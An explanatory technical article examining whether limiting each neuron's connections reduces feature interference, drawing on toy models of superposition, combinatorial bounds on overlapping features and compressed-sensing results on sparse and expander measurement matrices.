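# How limiting a neuron's connections affects feature interference: arguments from toy models and compressed sensing

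## What is feature interference, and why might fewer connections reduce it?

An artificial neural network processes its input in layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The ReLU, a common choice, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of what trained networks compute, would be much easier if each neuron stood for one recognisable property of the input. This seems to be rare in language models, where a neuron usually responds to several unrelated properties and a property usually shows up across several neurons.

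Feature interference occurs when properties represented by the same neurons make one another harder to read accurately. A leading explanation is that networks represent more properties than they have neurons, so the properties have to share. Dense wiring may make the interference worse, since every neuron in an ordinary layer connects to everything in the layer below. But limiting connections might also reduce the number of properties a layer can handle.

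### Features, directions and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents or computes, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a text is in French. This definition is loose, and *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers several working definitions without firmly committing to any. That study of very small networks, from the AI company Anthropic, supplied much of the field's vocabulary.

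In a layer with *n* neurons and *m* features, the activations on any input form a list of *n* numbers, which is a point in *n*-dimensional space. Each feature *i* has a direction *w*ᵢ in that space, a list of *n* numbers that gives the feature's effect on each neuron. If the features have values *f*₁, …, *f*ₘ on some input, the layer's activation is the sum *h* = *f*₁*w*₁ + … + *f*ₘ*w*ₘ. Each neuron corresponds to one axis of the space. The axes matter because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so it affects a direction along an axis differently from a slanted one.

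A later layer gets at feature *i* through a read-off, a weighted sum of the neuron activations. The simplest read-off uses the feature's own direction as the weights. If all directions have length one, the result is

*w*ᵢ · *h* = *f*ᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ) *f*ⱼ

The first term is the value sought. The rest is interference, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), calls cross-talk. The dot product *w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ (the sum of the products of the two lists' matching entries) measures how much feature *j* leaks into the reading of feature *i*. It is zero when the two directions are perpendicular. But at most *n* directions can be mutually perpendicular in *n* dimensions, so when there are more features than dimensions, some of the dot products cannot be zero. Representing more features than there are dimensions is called superposition.

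With two neurons, feature 1 can lie on the first axis, (1, 0), and feature 2 on the second, (0, 1). Each neuron then responds to one feature, and the dot product of the two directions is zero. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), each neuron responds to both features, which makes it polysemantic. The dot product is still zero, and a read-off still recovers both features exactly. Shi and colleagues use this rotation to show that polysemantic neurons can exist without interference, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also warns that polysemantic neurons alone don't prove superposition.

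Three features can't all have perpendicular directions in two dimensions. The most even arrangement puts them 120 degrees apart, at (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which gives every pair a dot product of −0.5. If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the three read-offs are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU sets the two negative read-offs to zero, and the recovery is exact. If features 1 and 2 are both active with value 1, the read-offs are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature appears at half its strength. If all three are equally active, their directions cancel and the layer's activation is the same as for an empty input, so no method of reading it can tell the two inputs apart.

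So the damage from interference depends on how often features are active together. Shi and colleagues work out the smallest case, two on-off features in a single dimension, each active with probability *p*. One option is to store one feature and always report the other as absent, which gives an expected squared error of *p*. The other is to point the two features in opposite directions along the dimension, which fails only when both are active and gives an expected squared error of 2*p*². When *p* is 1 in 100, sharing the dimension gives an error of 0.0002, fifty times smaller than the 0.01 from storing only one feature. Sharing gives the larger error when *p* is above one half.

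### Three things called sparse

That example depends on feature sparsity, which means that only a few features, at most *s* of the *m*, are active on any one input. Feature sparsity is a property of the data and the features. Some features of language are extremely sparse. Elhage and colleagues suppose that people with a modest public presence, including several of themselves, come up far less than once per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

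A layer has activation sparsity when most of its neurons output zero on a given input, and which neurons output zero changes from one input to the next. Feature sparsity does not guarantee activation sparsity, because a single active feature whose direction has a nonzero component on every neuron can activate a large part of the layer.

Weight sparsity means that most entries of the weight matrices are exactly zero, so the missing connections are missing on every input. This is the kind of sparsity that limits a neuron's connections, and it can occur with or without the other two. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) set separate limits on nonzero weights and nonzero activations in language models trained at OpenAI. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, while 1 activation in 4 may be. They also point out that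 mixture-of-experts models, which run only a few blocks of neurons on each input, are often called "sparse" even though nearly all of their weights are nonzero.

A single neuron's weight sparsity is described by its fan-in, the number of nonzero connections into it, and its fan-out, the number of nonzero connections out of it. A fan-in cap, *c*, is the largest fan-in allowed for any neuron. This is stricter than a limit on the total number of nonzero weights, because a matrix can be sparse on average and still contain a few neurons with a very large fan-in.

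### Connections to features and connections to channels

In small theoretical models, each input usually carries exactly one feature, so a neuron with ten connections reads ten features. In a language model, layers read from and write to a shared list of numbers, the residual stream, whose entries are called channels. A neuron's physical connections go to these channels, where features may themselves be in superposition, so the number of connections may not match the number of features the neuron reads.

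Suppose the three features at 120 degrees are represented in two channels, and a neuron in the next layer has a single connection, of weight 1, to the first channel. Its input is *f*₁ − 0.5*f*₂ − 0.5*f*₃, so its fan-in is one channel but three features. Conversely, a neuron meant to respond to one feature may need connections to many channels if that feature's direction has nonzero components in many of them.

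When two layers both hold features in superposition, the connections between those features must share the physical weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls this general effect weight superposition. The effective connection from one feature to another, found by multiplying through the channels between them, is a virtual weight. Some virtual weights are useful, but others exist only because there are too few channels to keep the features separate.

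*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a follow-up from the same group, studies a one-layer model with 256 channels and 2.9 million parameters. Giving every pair of tokens, positions, features and outputs connected through those channels its own virtual weight takes about 331 million weights. One of the larger weights connects the token "IN" to the continuation "utions". That sequence never occurs in the training data, so the weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output.

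A theorem may assume a cap on how many features a neuron reads, whereas Gao and colleagues limit how many weights connect it to channels. The two limits are similar only if each channel carries few features, which needs to be checked before applying the theorem to language models.

### Why fewer connections might help, and why they might not

The case for a limit starts from the dot product. Written out neuron by neuron, the interference between features *i* and *j* is

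*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ = *w*ᵢ₁*w*ⱼ₁ + *w*ᵢ₂*w*ⱼ₂ + … + *w*ᵢₙ*w*ⱼₙ

where *w*ᵢₖ is the connection between feature *i* and neuron *k*. A neuron adds to this sum only if it connects to both features. If no neuron does, the interference is exactly zero. A neuron with *c* connections can therefore be a meeting place for at most *c*(*c* − 1)/2 pairs of features. With ten connections that is 45 pairs; with a connection to each of 1,000 features it is 499,500. (This is plain counting, not a published result.) Elhage and colleagues make the same link in their models with a ReLU hidden layer, where one can spot a polysemantic neuron simply by its having more than one weight.

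Gao and colleagues hypothesize that if each neuron can read from and write to only a few channels, training is less likely to spread a concept over many channels or use more neurons for it than it needs. Each neuron would then serve fewer features, and each feature would occupy fewer channels and neurons. Both changes should make a network easier to read, but they don't determine how strong the remaining interference will be. That depends on how much each pair of features overlaps, as well as how many pairs overlap. Two features that share only one neuron can still interfere badly if that neuron carries most of both.

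The opposing intuition is that removing weights makes features share neurons more, because a network resorts to sharing when it runs short of room, and fewer weights leave less room. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) states the superposition hypothesis in these terms, saying that a dense layer approximates a much wider sparse one and that each neuron in the dense layer takes on several features to make up for the missing width. Plettscher's bachelor's thesis on removing parts of trained networks, *Influence of Pruning on Polysemanticity in Artificial Neural Networks*, began from a similar expectation, that the surviving neurons would have to take over the features of the removed ones and so become more polysemantic.

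Both of these examples remove neurons, though, whereas a fan-in cap removes connections and leaves the layer with as many axes as before. The scarcity argument carries over only if weights are the resource that runs out first, and even then a cap puts a hard limit on how many features one neuron can take on. The two intuitions differ on whether a network that loses connections also gives up features. If it does, the features it keeps may interfere less. If the task requires it to keep them all, each neuron will probably use every connection it has, and the features may be read less reliably than under dense wiring. Lower interference is therefore not necessarily an improvement, since a layer that represents two of 100 features cleanly and ignores the rest has no interference.

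### Storing or computing, fewer weights or more neurons

Whether a cap on connections hurts depends first on whether the layer has to store features or compute with them. Storing features means holding their values so they can be recovered later. Computing means producing something new from them, which requires the nonlinear function to act on the right inputs. A layer performs computation in superposition when it computes more functions of the features than it has neurons, by having the functions share neurons. Elhage and colleagues found that small trained networks can do this for a simple function, the absolute value.

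The absolute value of a feature *x* equals ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Computing it takes two neurons if nothing is shared, and each needs only one input. The logical AND of two on-off features is 1 when both are active and 0 otherwise. One neuron can compute it as ReLU(*x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1), but that neuron needs both inputs. A weighted sum of neurons that read one feature each can't compute it, because in such a sum switching on *x*₂ has the same effect whether or not *x*₁ is active. So a layer with a fan-in cap of one could store features and compute absolute values, but it couldn't compute an AND. We can therefore infer little about a cap's effect on computation from evidence that it doesn't harm storage. Shi and colleagues also treat capacity for storage and capacity for computation separately, since they put different demands on the width of a layer.

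The effect of removing connections from each neuron also depends on what happens to the rest of the network. A layer of 100 neurons with 100 inputs each has 10,000 weights. Capping the fan-in at 10 while keeping 100 neurons removes nine tenths of those weights. Spreading the 10,000 weights over 1,000 neurons with 10 inputs each instead gives the layer ten times as many dimensions. Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) study this second case in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*. They start from the idea that features interfere because they have to share neurons, and ask what happens when the same number of nonzero weights is spread over more neurons.

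An improvement in the wider layer may come from its extra neurons rather than its sparse connections. More neurons provide more dimensions, which leave room for more perpendicular directions, and with enough dimensions superposition becomes unnecessary. The fair comparison depends on whether neurons or arithmetic are the scarce resource. Elhage and colleagues argued that superposition probably helps a great deal when the number of neurons is fixed, but that the amount of arithmetic a network performs is the more basic limit. In ordinary dense networks, adding neurons also adds arithmetic. Weight sparsity could allow more neurons for the same amount of arithmetic, because a computer can in principle skip multiplications by zero.

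## How many features can a layer store when each neuron may connect to only a few of them?

Storage is the simpler of the two jobs, and it is the only one that the main toy model of Elhage and colleagues performs. The model compresses a list of feature values into fewer numbers, then reconstructs the list from them. Every error in the reconstruction therefore comes either from a feature the layer left out or from interference among the features it kept.

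### The toy model

The input *x* lists the values *x*₁, …, *x*ₘ of the *m* features. Each value is nonzero with a small probability *p*, in which case it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The encoder *W* is a matrix with *n* rows and *m* columns, where *n* is smaller than *m*, and its column *i* is the direction *w*ᵢ. The layer computes *h* = *Wx* and rebuilds the input as

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

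Here *W*ᵀ is *W* with its rows and columns swapped, so each feature's own direction serves as its read-off. The entry of *W*ᵀ*W* in row *i* and column *j* is the dot product *w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ. The bias *b* is a list of *m* constants, one for each read-off. Training adjusts *W* and *b* to minimise

*L* = Σₓ Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ)²

The outer sum runs over the inputs, and the importance *I*ᵢ sets how much an error in feature *i* counts.

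The *n* hidden units are neurons only in a loose sense, because they sum their inputs and only the outputs pass through a ReLU. Since the same matrix encodes and decodes, limiting how many features a hidden unit receives also limits how many outputs it contributes to.

When features are rare, nearly all inputs that contain anything contain a single active feature. For a feature with value 1 and nothing else active, Elhage and colleagues reduce the loss to two terms:

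Σᵢ *I*ᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖*w*ᵢ‖² + *b*ᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ *I*ⱼ ReLU(*w*ᵢ · *w*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ)²

The first term falls as more features have a direction *w*ᵢ whose length ‖*w*ᵢ‖ is close to one. The second term is the interference. Without the ReLU on the output, positive and negative interference both count in full, and there is never a benefit to storing more than *n* features.

### When an extra feature is worth storing

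Suppose all features are equally important and the layer leaves one out, so its output for that feature is always zero. The expected squared error for that feature is *p*/3, because the feature is active with probability *p* and the average square of a value between 0 and 1 is 1/3. Storing the feature could therefore reduce the error by at most *p*/3.

Whether a feature is worth storing depends on the signs of its overlaps with other features. A negative overlap, like that of the two opposite features in one dimension, causes an error only when both features are active, which happens with probability *p*². With a positive overlap *g* and no bias, an inactive feature is falsely read as *g* times the active feature's value on almost every input where either is active. If *p* is 1 in 100, exactly one of the two features is active on about 1 input in 50, and both are active on 1 in 10,000.

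A negative bias can remove false readings by pushing them below zero, but it lowers the reading of an active feature by the same amount. Elhage and colleagues found that trained models compensate by making the directions longer, which restores strong activations but leaves weak ones too low.

This explains the order in which arrangements appeared as the inputs became sparser. With five features of different importance and two hidden units, the model at first gave the two most important features one dimension each and ignored the rest. When 80 per cent of the values were zero, it stored four features as two antipodal pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in exactly opposite directions, and ignored the fifth. At 90 per cent, it stored all five as a pentagon.

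### Five features on two neurons

The pentagon is a good place to test a cap, because it is the smallest of these arrangements that has to put up with positive overlaps. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, with a dot product of 0.31, and the others are 144 degrees apart, with a dot product of −0.81. If one feature is active with value 1, its two neighbours each get a false reading of 0.31 and the ReLU silences the other two. The squared error is 0.19. Two antipodal pairs make no error on the four features they store and an error of 1 on the fifth, which averages 0.20 over the five. So without a bias the pentagon barely wins. (These figures, and the others for this example, are plain arithmetic on the model, not published results.)

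The bias makes the pentagon better than the two antipodal pairs. Lengthening all five directions by a fifth and setting every bias to −0.45 removes the false readings. For inputs with one active feature of random value, the average squared error is then 0.032, compared with 0.067 for the pairs. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), a mathematical study of the two-neuron model, identifies the regular pentagon as a critical point of the loss, where small changes to the weights don't change the loss to first order.

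If each feature can connect to only one neuron, the only unit directions left are (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). These form two antipodal pairs, but they rule out the pentagon. A fifth feature has to point the same way as one of the other four. When only one of those two features is active, both read-offs respond, and without a bias no choice of lengths brings their combined error below that of leaving one of them out.

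A looser cap has a milder effect. At most one of the regular pentagon's five directions can lie on an axis, so it needs at least nine connections, five on one neuron and four on the other. A fan-in cap of four rules this out, but the layer could still hold a distorted pentagon with two features on the axes, 90 degrees apart, and the other four gaps at 67.5 degrees each. Its larger overlaps require a stronger bias, and its average error is about 0.049, between the errors of the regular pentagon and the two pairs.

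So the cap makes a layer worse only when the inputs are sparse enough for the pentagon to be the better choice. Elhage and colleagues found that even a modest change in how often one feature is active can make antipodal pairs better again. They trained models in which every feature was active 5 per cent of the time and then made one feature rarer. Once it was active about 2.5 times less often than the others, the best solution dropped it and stored the other four as antipodal pairs, which a layer with one connection per feature could also do.

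### A cap gives the model preferred axes

Without a cap on connections, the hidden layer's axes have no special role, because rotating all the feature directions together preserves their dot products and therefore the outputs and the loss. But rotation can change the number of connections. An antipodal pair of features uses two connections when it lies along an axis and four after a 45-degree turn. A cap therefore allows some rotations of a solution and forbids others with the same loss. The axes then form what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis, meaning they differ from other directions. In their models, the privileged basis came from putting a ReLU on the hidden layer.

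We therefore can't tell from the overlaps alone how many connections a feature needs. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer et al., 2026) analyses the same toy model through the eigenvalues of *WW*ᵀ, which describe how strongly the features together fill each part of the space. Rotation doesn't change these eigenvalues, so a densely wired layer and a sparsely wired one can have the same eigenvalues.

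Rotating a layer can make its wiring sparser. In a model with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, Elhage and colleagues found that the features formed small groups: antipodal pairs, triangles, tetrahedra (four features in three dimensions), pentagons and square antiprisms (eight features in three dimensions). The groups were often perpendicular to one another. One can rotate such a layer until each group has its own neurons, and then no neuron connects to more features than its group contains. Antipodal pairs store two features per neuron with a fan-in of two, and pentagons store 2.5 with a fan-in of five. Antiprisms store about 2.7 with a fan-in of at most eight, so a limit of eight connections per neuron would allow all of these arrangements.

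This may not carry over to real networks. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the tidy geometry was partly specific to their model. Shi and colleagues point out that a related model with a quadratic loss favours one large group in cases where the ReLU model forms several small ones, and a large group may have no rotation that gives it sparse wiring.

### Counting connections

For layers too large to draw, one can start by counting connections. If each of *m* features connects to *r* neurons, there are *m* · *r* connections. If each of *n* neurons connects to *c* features, there are *n* · *c*. These are the same connections counted from opposite ends, so

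*m* · *r* = *n* · *c*

and the number of features per neuron, *m*/*n*, equals *c*/*r*. When some neurons have fewer than *c* connections, *m* can only be smaller. Superposition needs *c* to be larger than *r*, which means that each neuron must read more features than each feature has neurons. For *r* = 1 this is the pigeonhole argument in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026): with more features than neurons, the features cannot each have a neuron of their own.

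One of the trained models fits the formula. Elhage and colleagues built a small model with ten features, five hidden neurons and a ReLU on the hidden layer. They trained it a thousand times at each level of sparsity and kept the run with the lowest loss. When features were active at most 4 per cent of the time, each feature corresponded to a pair of neurons, and five neurons form exactly ten pairs. Here *r* is 2, *c* averages 4, and there are two features per neuron. However, the researchers warned that the hidden ReLU does nothing useful in this model except restrict how it can encode the features.

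With the number of neurons and the fan-in cap fixed, spreading each feature over more neurons reduces the number of features. The formula alone gives the most features at *r* = 1, but with one connection per feature, a neuron can hold only two distinguishable features, one on its positive side and one on its negative side, and any further connections are wasted. A larger *r* gives the layer more combinations of neurons, which it needs to keep its features distinguishable.

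### Keeping the overlaps small

Suppose each feature connects to *r* neurons with equal positive weights. If its direction has length one, each weight is 1/√*r*. Two features that share *k* neurons then have a dot product of *k*/*r*, so allowing any two features to share at most λ neurons limits their interference.

This gives an upper bound on the number of features. Consider all the groups of λ + 1 neurons in the layer, of which there are C(*n*, λ+1), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Each feature's set of neurons contains C(*r*, λ+1) of these groups. No group can belong to two features, because those features would then share λ + 1 neurons. The number of features is therefore at most

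C(*n*, λ+1) / C(*r*, λ+1)

Take a layer of 100 neurons and require every dot product to be at most 1/4. Features with four neurons each may share one, features with eight may share two, and features with twelve may share three. The table gives the bound for each case and the average fan-in that a layer would need to reach it. The last three columns combine the bound with the connection count, for fan-in caps of 8, 33 and 231. (The formula is a standard one in combinatorics, and applying it to neurons takes only arithmetic.)

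| Neurons per feature | Most features without a cap | Average fan-in needed | Most features, cap 8 | Most features, cap 33 | Most features, cap 231 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 825 | 33 | 200 | 825 | 825 |
| 8 | 2,887 | 231 | 100 | 412 | 2,887 |
| 12 | 7,921 | 951 | 66 | 275 | 1,925 |

Without a cap on the number of features each neuron can connect to, spreading each feature over more neurons allows many more features at the same level of overlap. Under a tight cap, it allows fewer, because each connection used for one feature is unavailable to the others. With a cap of eight and twelve neurons per feature, the layer can hold at most 66 features, which is fewer than its number of neurons.

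A layer of 100 neurons can reach the bound of 825 features exactly if the four-neuron sets form a Steiner system, in which every pair of neurons appears together in exactly one set. Mathematicians have known since the 1960s that such a system exists for 100 points. Each neuron then connects to 33 features. The larger bounds in the first column of results may not be attainable.

The 200 features under a cap of eight can also be achieved, with the following arrangement. We divide the 100 neurons into four groups of 25 and number the neurons in each group from 0 to 24. We label each feature with a different pair of numbers, *a* from 0 to 24 and *j* from 0 to 7. We then connect it to neuron *a* in the first group, *a* + *j* in the second, 2*a* + *j* in the third and 3*a* + 2*j* in the fourth, starting again from 0 after 24. Any two of a feature's neurons determine *a* and *j*, so two different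 features never share more than one neuron. Each neuron connects to exactly eight features.

Cutting the connections per neuron from 33 to eight removes about three quarters of the features. Those that remain interfere with each other less, because each shares a neuron with only 28 others instead of 128. If each feature is active on 1 input in 100, the expected number of active features that overlap with a given one falls from 1.3 to 0.3.

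With four connections per feature, the total squared overlap between features can come close to its minimum. Shi and colleagues give a lower limit of *m*(*m* − *n*)/*n* for *m* directions of length one in *n* dimensions, regardless of how many neurons each feature connects to. For 825 features and 100 neurons, the limit is about 5,981, and the Steiner system's total is 6,600, about 10% more. For 200 features, the limit is 200, and the arrangement above has a total of 350. A hundred antipodal pairs reach that limit exactly, with a fan-in of two, but two opposite features of equal strength cancel completely when both are active. In the four-neuron arrangement, an active feature can change another feature's reading by at most a quarter of the active feature's value, though the bias has to offset the positive overlaps.

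What sparse wiring cannot do is make the individual overlaps very small. With equal positive weights, two features that share even one neuron have a dot product of at least 1/*r*. To keep every nonzero overlap below some small number ε, each feature needs more than 1/ε neurons, and the connection count then allows fewer than *c* · ε features per neuron. For overlaps below 0.1 and a cap of eight, that is fewer than 0.8 features per neuron, which rules out superposition of this kind. (The next section takes up how small the overlaps need to be for recovery.)

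### What dense wiring adds

Dense wiring avoids this limit by using both positive and negative weights. If two features share many neurons and their weights agree in sign on about half of them, the terms of their dot product mostly cancel. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) gives a construction that connects every feature to every neuron with a weight of 1/√*n* or −1/√*n*, and a result from number theory guarantees that the signs nearly balance for every pair of features. With 64 neurons, each with 4,096 connections, the construction provides 4,096 directions with no dot product larger than 1/4. That is 64 features per neuron, compared with about eight for the Steiner system at the same overlap.

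The construction mainly serves to prove how much superposition can lower the loss. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner study a variant of the toy model that keeps the tied encoder and decoder but drops the bias, makes feature values as likely to be negative as positive, and replaces the ReLU with an odd power such as the cube. They measure how far the best weights reduce the loss compared with an output that is always zero. Without superposition, the reduction is of order *p* · *n*, since the layer can lower the loss by about *p* on each of *n* features, and a linear output does no better.

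With the cube and superposition, the largest possible reduction is at most of order *p* · *n*³ and at least of order *p* · *n*³ or *n* · *p*^(1/3), whichever is smaller, provided there are more than *n*³ features. For very sparse inputs, with *p* below about 1/*n*³, the two bounds agree, and superposition improves on dedicated neurons by a factor of order *n*². For less sparse inputs the bounds differ, but another theorem limits the reduction to order *n* when the feature values have a well-behaved distribution, such as a bell curve. The researchers' numerical tests, with 10 and 15 hidden units and 6,000 features, matched the theory at small *p* and were inconclusive at larger *p*. The researchers doubt that ordinary training finds weights as structured as those in their proof.

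"Sparse" in the paper's title refers to inputs. The paper doesn't study a cap on connections, so the following argument is not from it. A feature with no connections contributes nothing to the reduction, and a connected feature contributes at most its average square, which is proportional to *p*. Under a fan-in cap, at most *n* · *c* features have a connection, so the reduction is at most of order *p* · *n* · *c*. To match dense wiring on very sparse inputs, *c* would have to grow like *n*². For such inputs, a cap lowers the number of features that a layer can usefully store, roughly in proportion to the connections it removes.

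Restricting weights to a few values, rather than limiting connections, also reduces the choice of directions. In a small informal experiment, one researcher retrained the ReLU toy model with BitNet-style layers, where each weight is −1, 0 or 1 times a common scale. With 20 features, five hidden units and each feature active 3 per cent of the time, the restricted model stored about as many features as the ordinary one. It used only antipodal pairs, while the ordinary model already used more crowded arrangements with positive overlaps. At most other levels of sparsity the two models looked alike. The researcher thought the work too slight for strong conclusions, and it doesn't test a fan-in cap because BitNet layers allow zeros without requiring them. The result is consistent with the pentagon example, where antipodal pairs were the arrangement that remained when directions were limited.

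### Sharing by accident

In the cases discussed so far, features share neurons because there are too few neurons. Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues showed in *What Causes Polysemanticity?* that sharing can also arise by chance when neurons are plentiful. In their model, a pressure towards using fewer connections causes this sharing.

Their report *Incidental polysemanticity* describes the mechanism in detail. The model is again an autoencoder with the same weights for encoding and decoding and a ReLU on the output, but it has at least as many neurons as features and no biases. It is trained on one feature at a time, with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute activations in the hidden layer. Since the active feature always has value 1, those activations equal its weights, so the penalty on activations is also a penalty on weights.

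Training to represent a feature increases each of its weights in proportion to the weight's current size, whereas the penalty shrinks every weight by the same amount. Weights above a threshold therefore grow, and the others shrink to zero. The threshold rises as the length of the feature's weight vector approaches one, until the feature has only one connection left, usually the one with the largest initial weight.

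Two features start with their largest weights on the same neuron with probability 1/*n*. If these weights have the same sign, the positive overlap causes errors, and training drives one or both features off the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the two features form an antipodal pair. They never appear together in this training, so the overlap causes no errors and both features stay on the neuron. There are about *m*²/2 pairs of features, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so about *m*²/(4*n*) neurons should end up shared. Lecomte and colleagues trained models with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and the counts followed this formula closely. The formula predicts 64 shared neurons in a model with 256 neurons, and four even in a model with 4,096, which has sixteen neurons for every feature.

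The penalty reduced the number of neurons per feature to one, but unlike a fan-in cap, it didn't limit the number of features per neuron. A cap of *c* = 1 would have prevented these collisions and, with this many neurons, wouldn't have reduced the number of features the layer could store. Adding neurons is a much less efficient remedy, because chance collisions become rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. As another remedy, *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests duplicating a shared neuron, halving the outgoing weights, adding a little noise to the incoming weights and continuing training, in the hope that each copy will keep one of the two features.

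A reader of the report objected that the result probably depends on features never appearing together. If they sometimes did, an antipodal pair would cause errors, and the reader expected training to break up most of the shared neurons. The reply was that the effect should mostly persist because unrelated features rarely occur together in practice. The reply added that someone should measure how the effect changes with how often features occur together.

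## How many neurons must each feature reach to be recovered?

The arrangements in the previous section keep any two features from overlapping too much, but small overlaps add up when many features are active. If 20 active features each have a value of 1 and leak a quarter of it into the reading of an absent feature, that feature reads 5, while a present one should read 1. One remedy is to make the overlaps smaller. Another is to replace the simple read-off with a method that uses the whole layer's activations to find the few features that could have produced them. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that developed in the mid-2000s, studies such methods.

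### Recovering a sparse list from a few sums

Suppose a list *x* has *m* entries, at most *s* of them nonzero, and we don't know which. We see only *n* measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries, with *n* much smaller than *m*. If *W* is the matrix of weights, the measurements are *h* = *Wx*. Infinitely many lists give the same *h*, but very few are sparse. If two different lists with at most *s* nonzero entries gave the same *h*, their difference would be a nonzero list with at most 2*s* nonzero entries that *W* maps to zero. So if *W* maps no such list to zero, *h* determines *x*.

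The toy model's hidden layer has the same equation, with features as the entries of *x* and neurons as the measurements. Each column of *W* therefore has *r* nonzero entries, where *r* is the number of neurons per feature, and the number of nonzero entries in a row is a neuron's fan-in.

With 100,000 features and 20 active, there are about 2²⁷¹ possible sets of active features, too many to try. The standard method instead finds the list with the smallest sum of absolute values among those that fit the measurements. This is a linear program, which computers solve reliably, and for a suitable *W* the answer is exactly *x*.

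About *s* · log(*m*/*s*) dense random measurements are enough. For any single sparse list, a suitably scaled random *W* nearly always preserves the length approximately, and the chance of a large error shrinks exponentially as *n* grows. The number of possible sets of active features grows roughly like (*m*/*s*)ˢ, whose logarithm is *s* · log(*m*/*s*). Once *n* is a large enough multiple of that logarithm, the chance of failure is small even summed over all the sets. *Restricted Isometry Property for General p-Norms* (Allen-Zhu, Gelashvili and Razenshteyn, 2014) credits this result to Candès and Tao, and cites later proofs that no matrix with this length-preserving property can have substantially fewer rows. For 100,000 features with 20 active, *s* · log(*m*/*s*) is about 170, using natural logarithms and leaving out the constant factor. Doubling the number of features raises it by only 8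 per cent.

### Two versions of the restricted isometry property

Preserving the size of every sparse list is called the restricted isometry property, or RIP. In its Euclidean form, RIP-2, it requires that

(1 − δ)‖*x*‖₂ ≤ ‖*Wx*‖₂ ≤ (1 + δ)‖*x*‖₂

for every *x* with at most *s* nonzero entries. Here ‖*x*‖₂ is ordinary length, the square root of the sum of squares, and δ is the permitted distortion. RIP-1 is the same condition with ‖*x*‖₁, the sum of absolute values. If the property holds for lists with 2*s* nonzero entries, it applies to the difference between any two *s*-sparse inputs, so inputs that differ a lot produce activations that differ a lot. Nelson and Nguyễn (2012), in *Sparsity Lower Bounds for Dimensionality Reducing Maps*, summarise the classical result that RIP-2 for 2*s* entries, with small enough distortion, lets the linear program recover every *s*-sparse list exactly.

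Neither RIP-1 nor RIP-2 implies the other. *Combining Geometry and Combinatorics* (Berinde, Gilbert and colleagues, 2008) compares an input with one feature of value 1 to an input with *s* features of value 1/*s*. Both inputs have the same sum of absolute values. In a dense random layer, the contributions of the *s* features partly cancel at every neuron, so the sum of the absolute activations is about √*s* times smaller than for the single feature. Dense random wiring therefore lacks RIP-1, although it has RIP-2.

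### Why a few connections per feature can be enough

Berinde and colleagues showed that very sparse wiring can have RIP-1. They connect each feature to exactly *r* neurons, with every connection having weight 1. The wiring is an expander if every set of *k* ≤ *s* features reaches at least (1 − ε) · *r* · *k* different neurons, so at most a fraction ε of the set's connections go to a neuron that another of its connections has already reached.

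The proof counts these collisions. We sort the active features from largest to smallest and add their connections in that order. A connection collides if its neuron already has one. Among the first *k* features, expansion allows at most ε · *r* · *k* collisions, for every *k*, so collisions can't be concentrated on the largest features. The colliding connections therefore carry at most ε · *r* · ‖*x*‖₁ in total, and the others carry at least (1 − ε) · *r* · ‖*x*‖₁. At worst, the colliding ones cancel an equal amount of the rest, which leaves

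(1 − 2ε) · *r* · ‖*x*‖₁ ≤ ‖*Wx*‖₁ ≤ *r* · ‖*x*‖₁

Dividing all the weights by *r* gives RIP-1. Berinde and colleagues proved the converse, that any matrix of zeros and ones that has *r* ones per column and satisfies RIP-1 must be an expander.

Connecting each feature to *r* randomly chosen neurons produces an expander with high probability if *r* is of order log(*m*/*s*)/ε and the number of neurons *n* is of order *s* · log(*m*/*s*)/ε². For fixed ε, dense random wiring needs the same number of neurons, up to a constant factor. If the expansion holds for sets of 2*s* features with ε below 1/6, the linear program recovers every *s*-sparse input exactly.

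Small experiments are consistent with this. Berinde and colleagues tested matrices with eight ones per column on lists of 200 entries, and recovery succeeded and failed at about the same sparsity levels as theory predicts for dense Gaussian matrices. In *Vanishingly Sparse Matrices and Expander Graphs, With Application to Compressed Sensing*, Bah and Tanner (2012) calculated guarantees for 1,024 measurements and found no gain from more than about 16 nonzeros per column. They also cite experiments in which matrices with seven nonzeros per column, with random signs, did about as well as dense Gaussian matrices.

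### What the Euclidean form demands

RIP-2 is much harder to achieve with sparse wiring. Chandar proved that a matrix without negative entries needs at least on the order of *s*² rows, and Allen-Zhu and colleagues report a later, stronger lower bound of *s*² · log(*m*/*s*).

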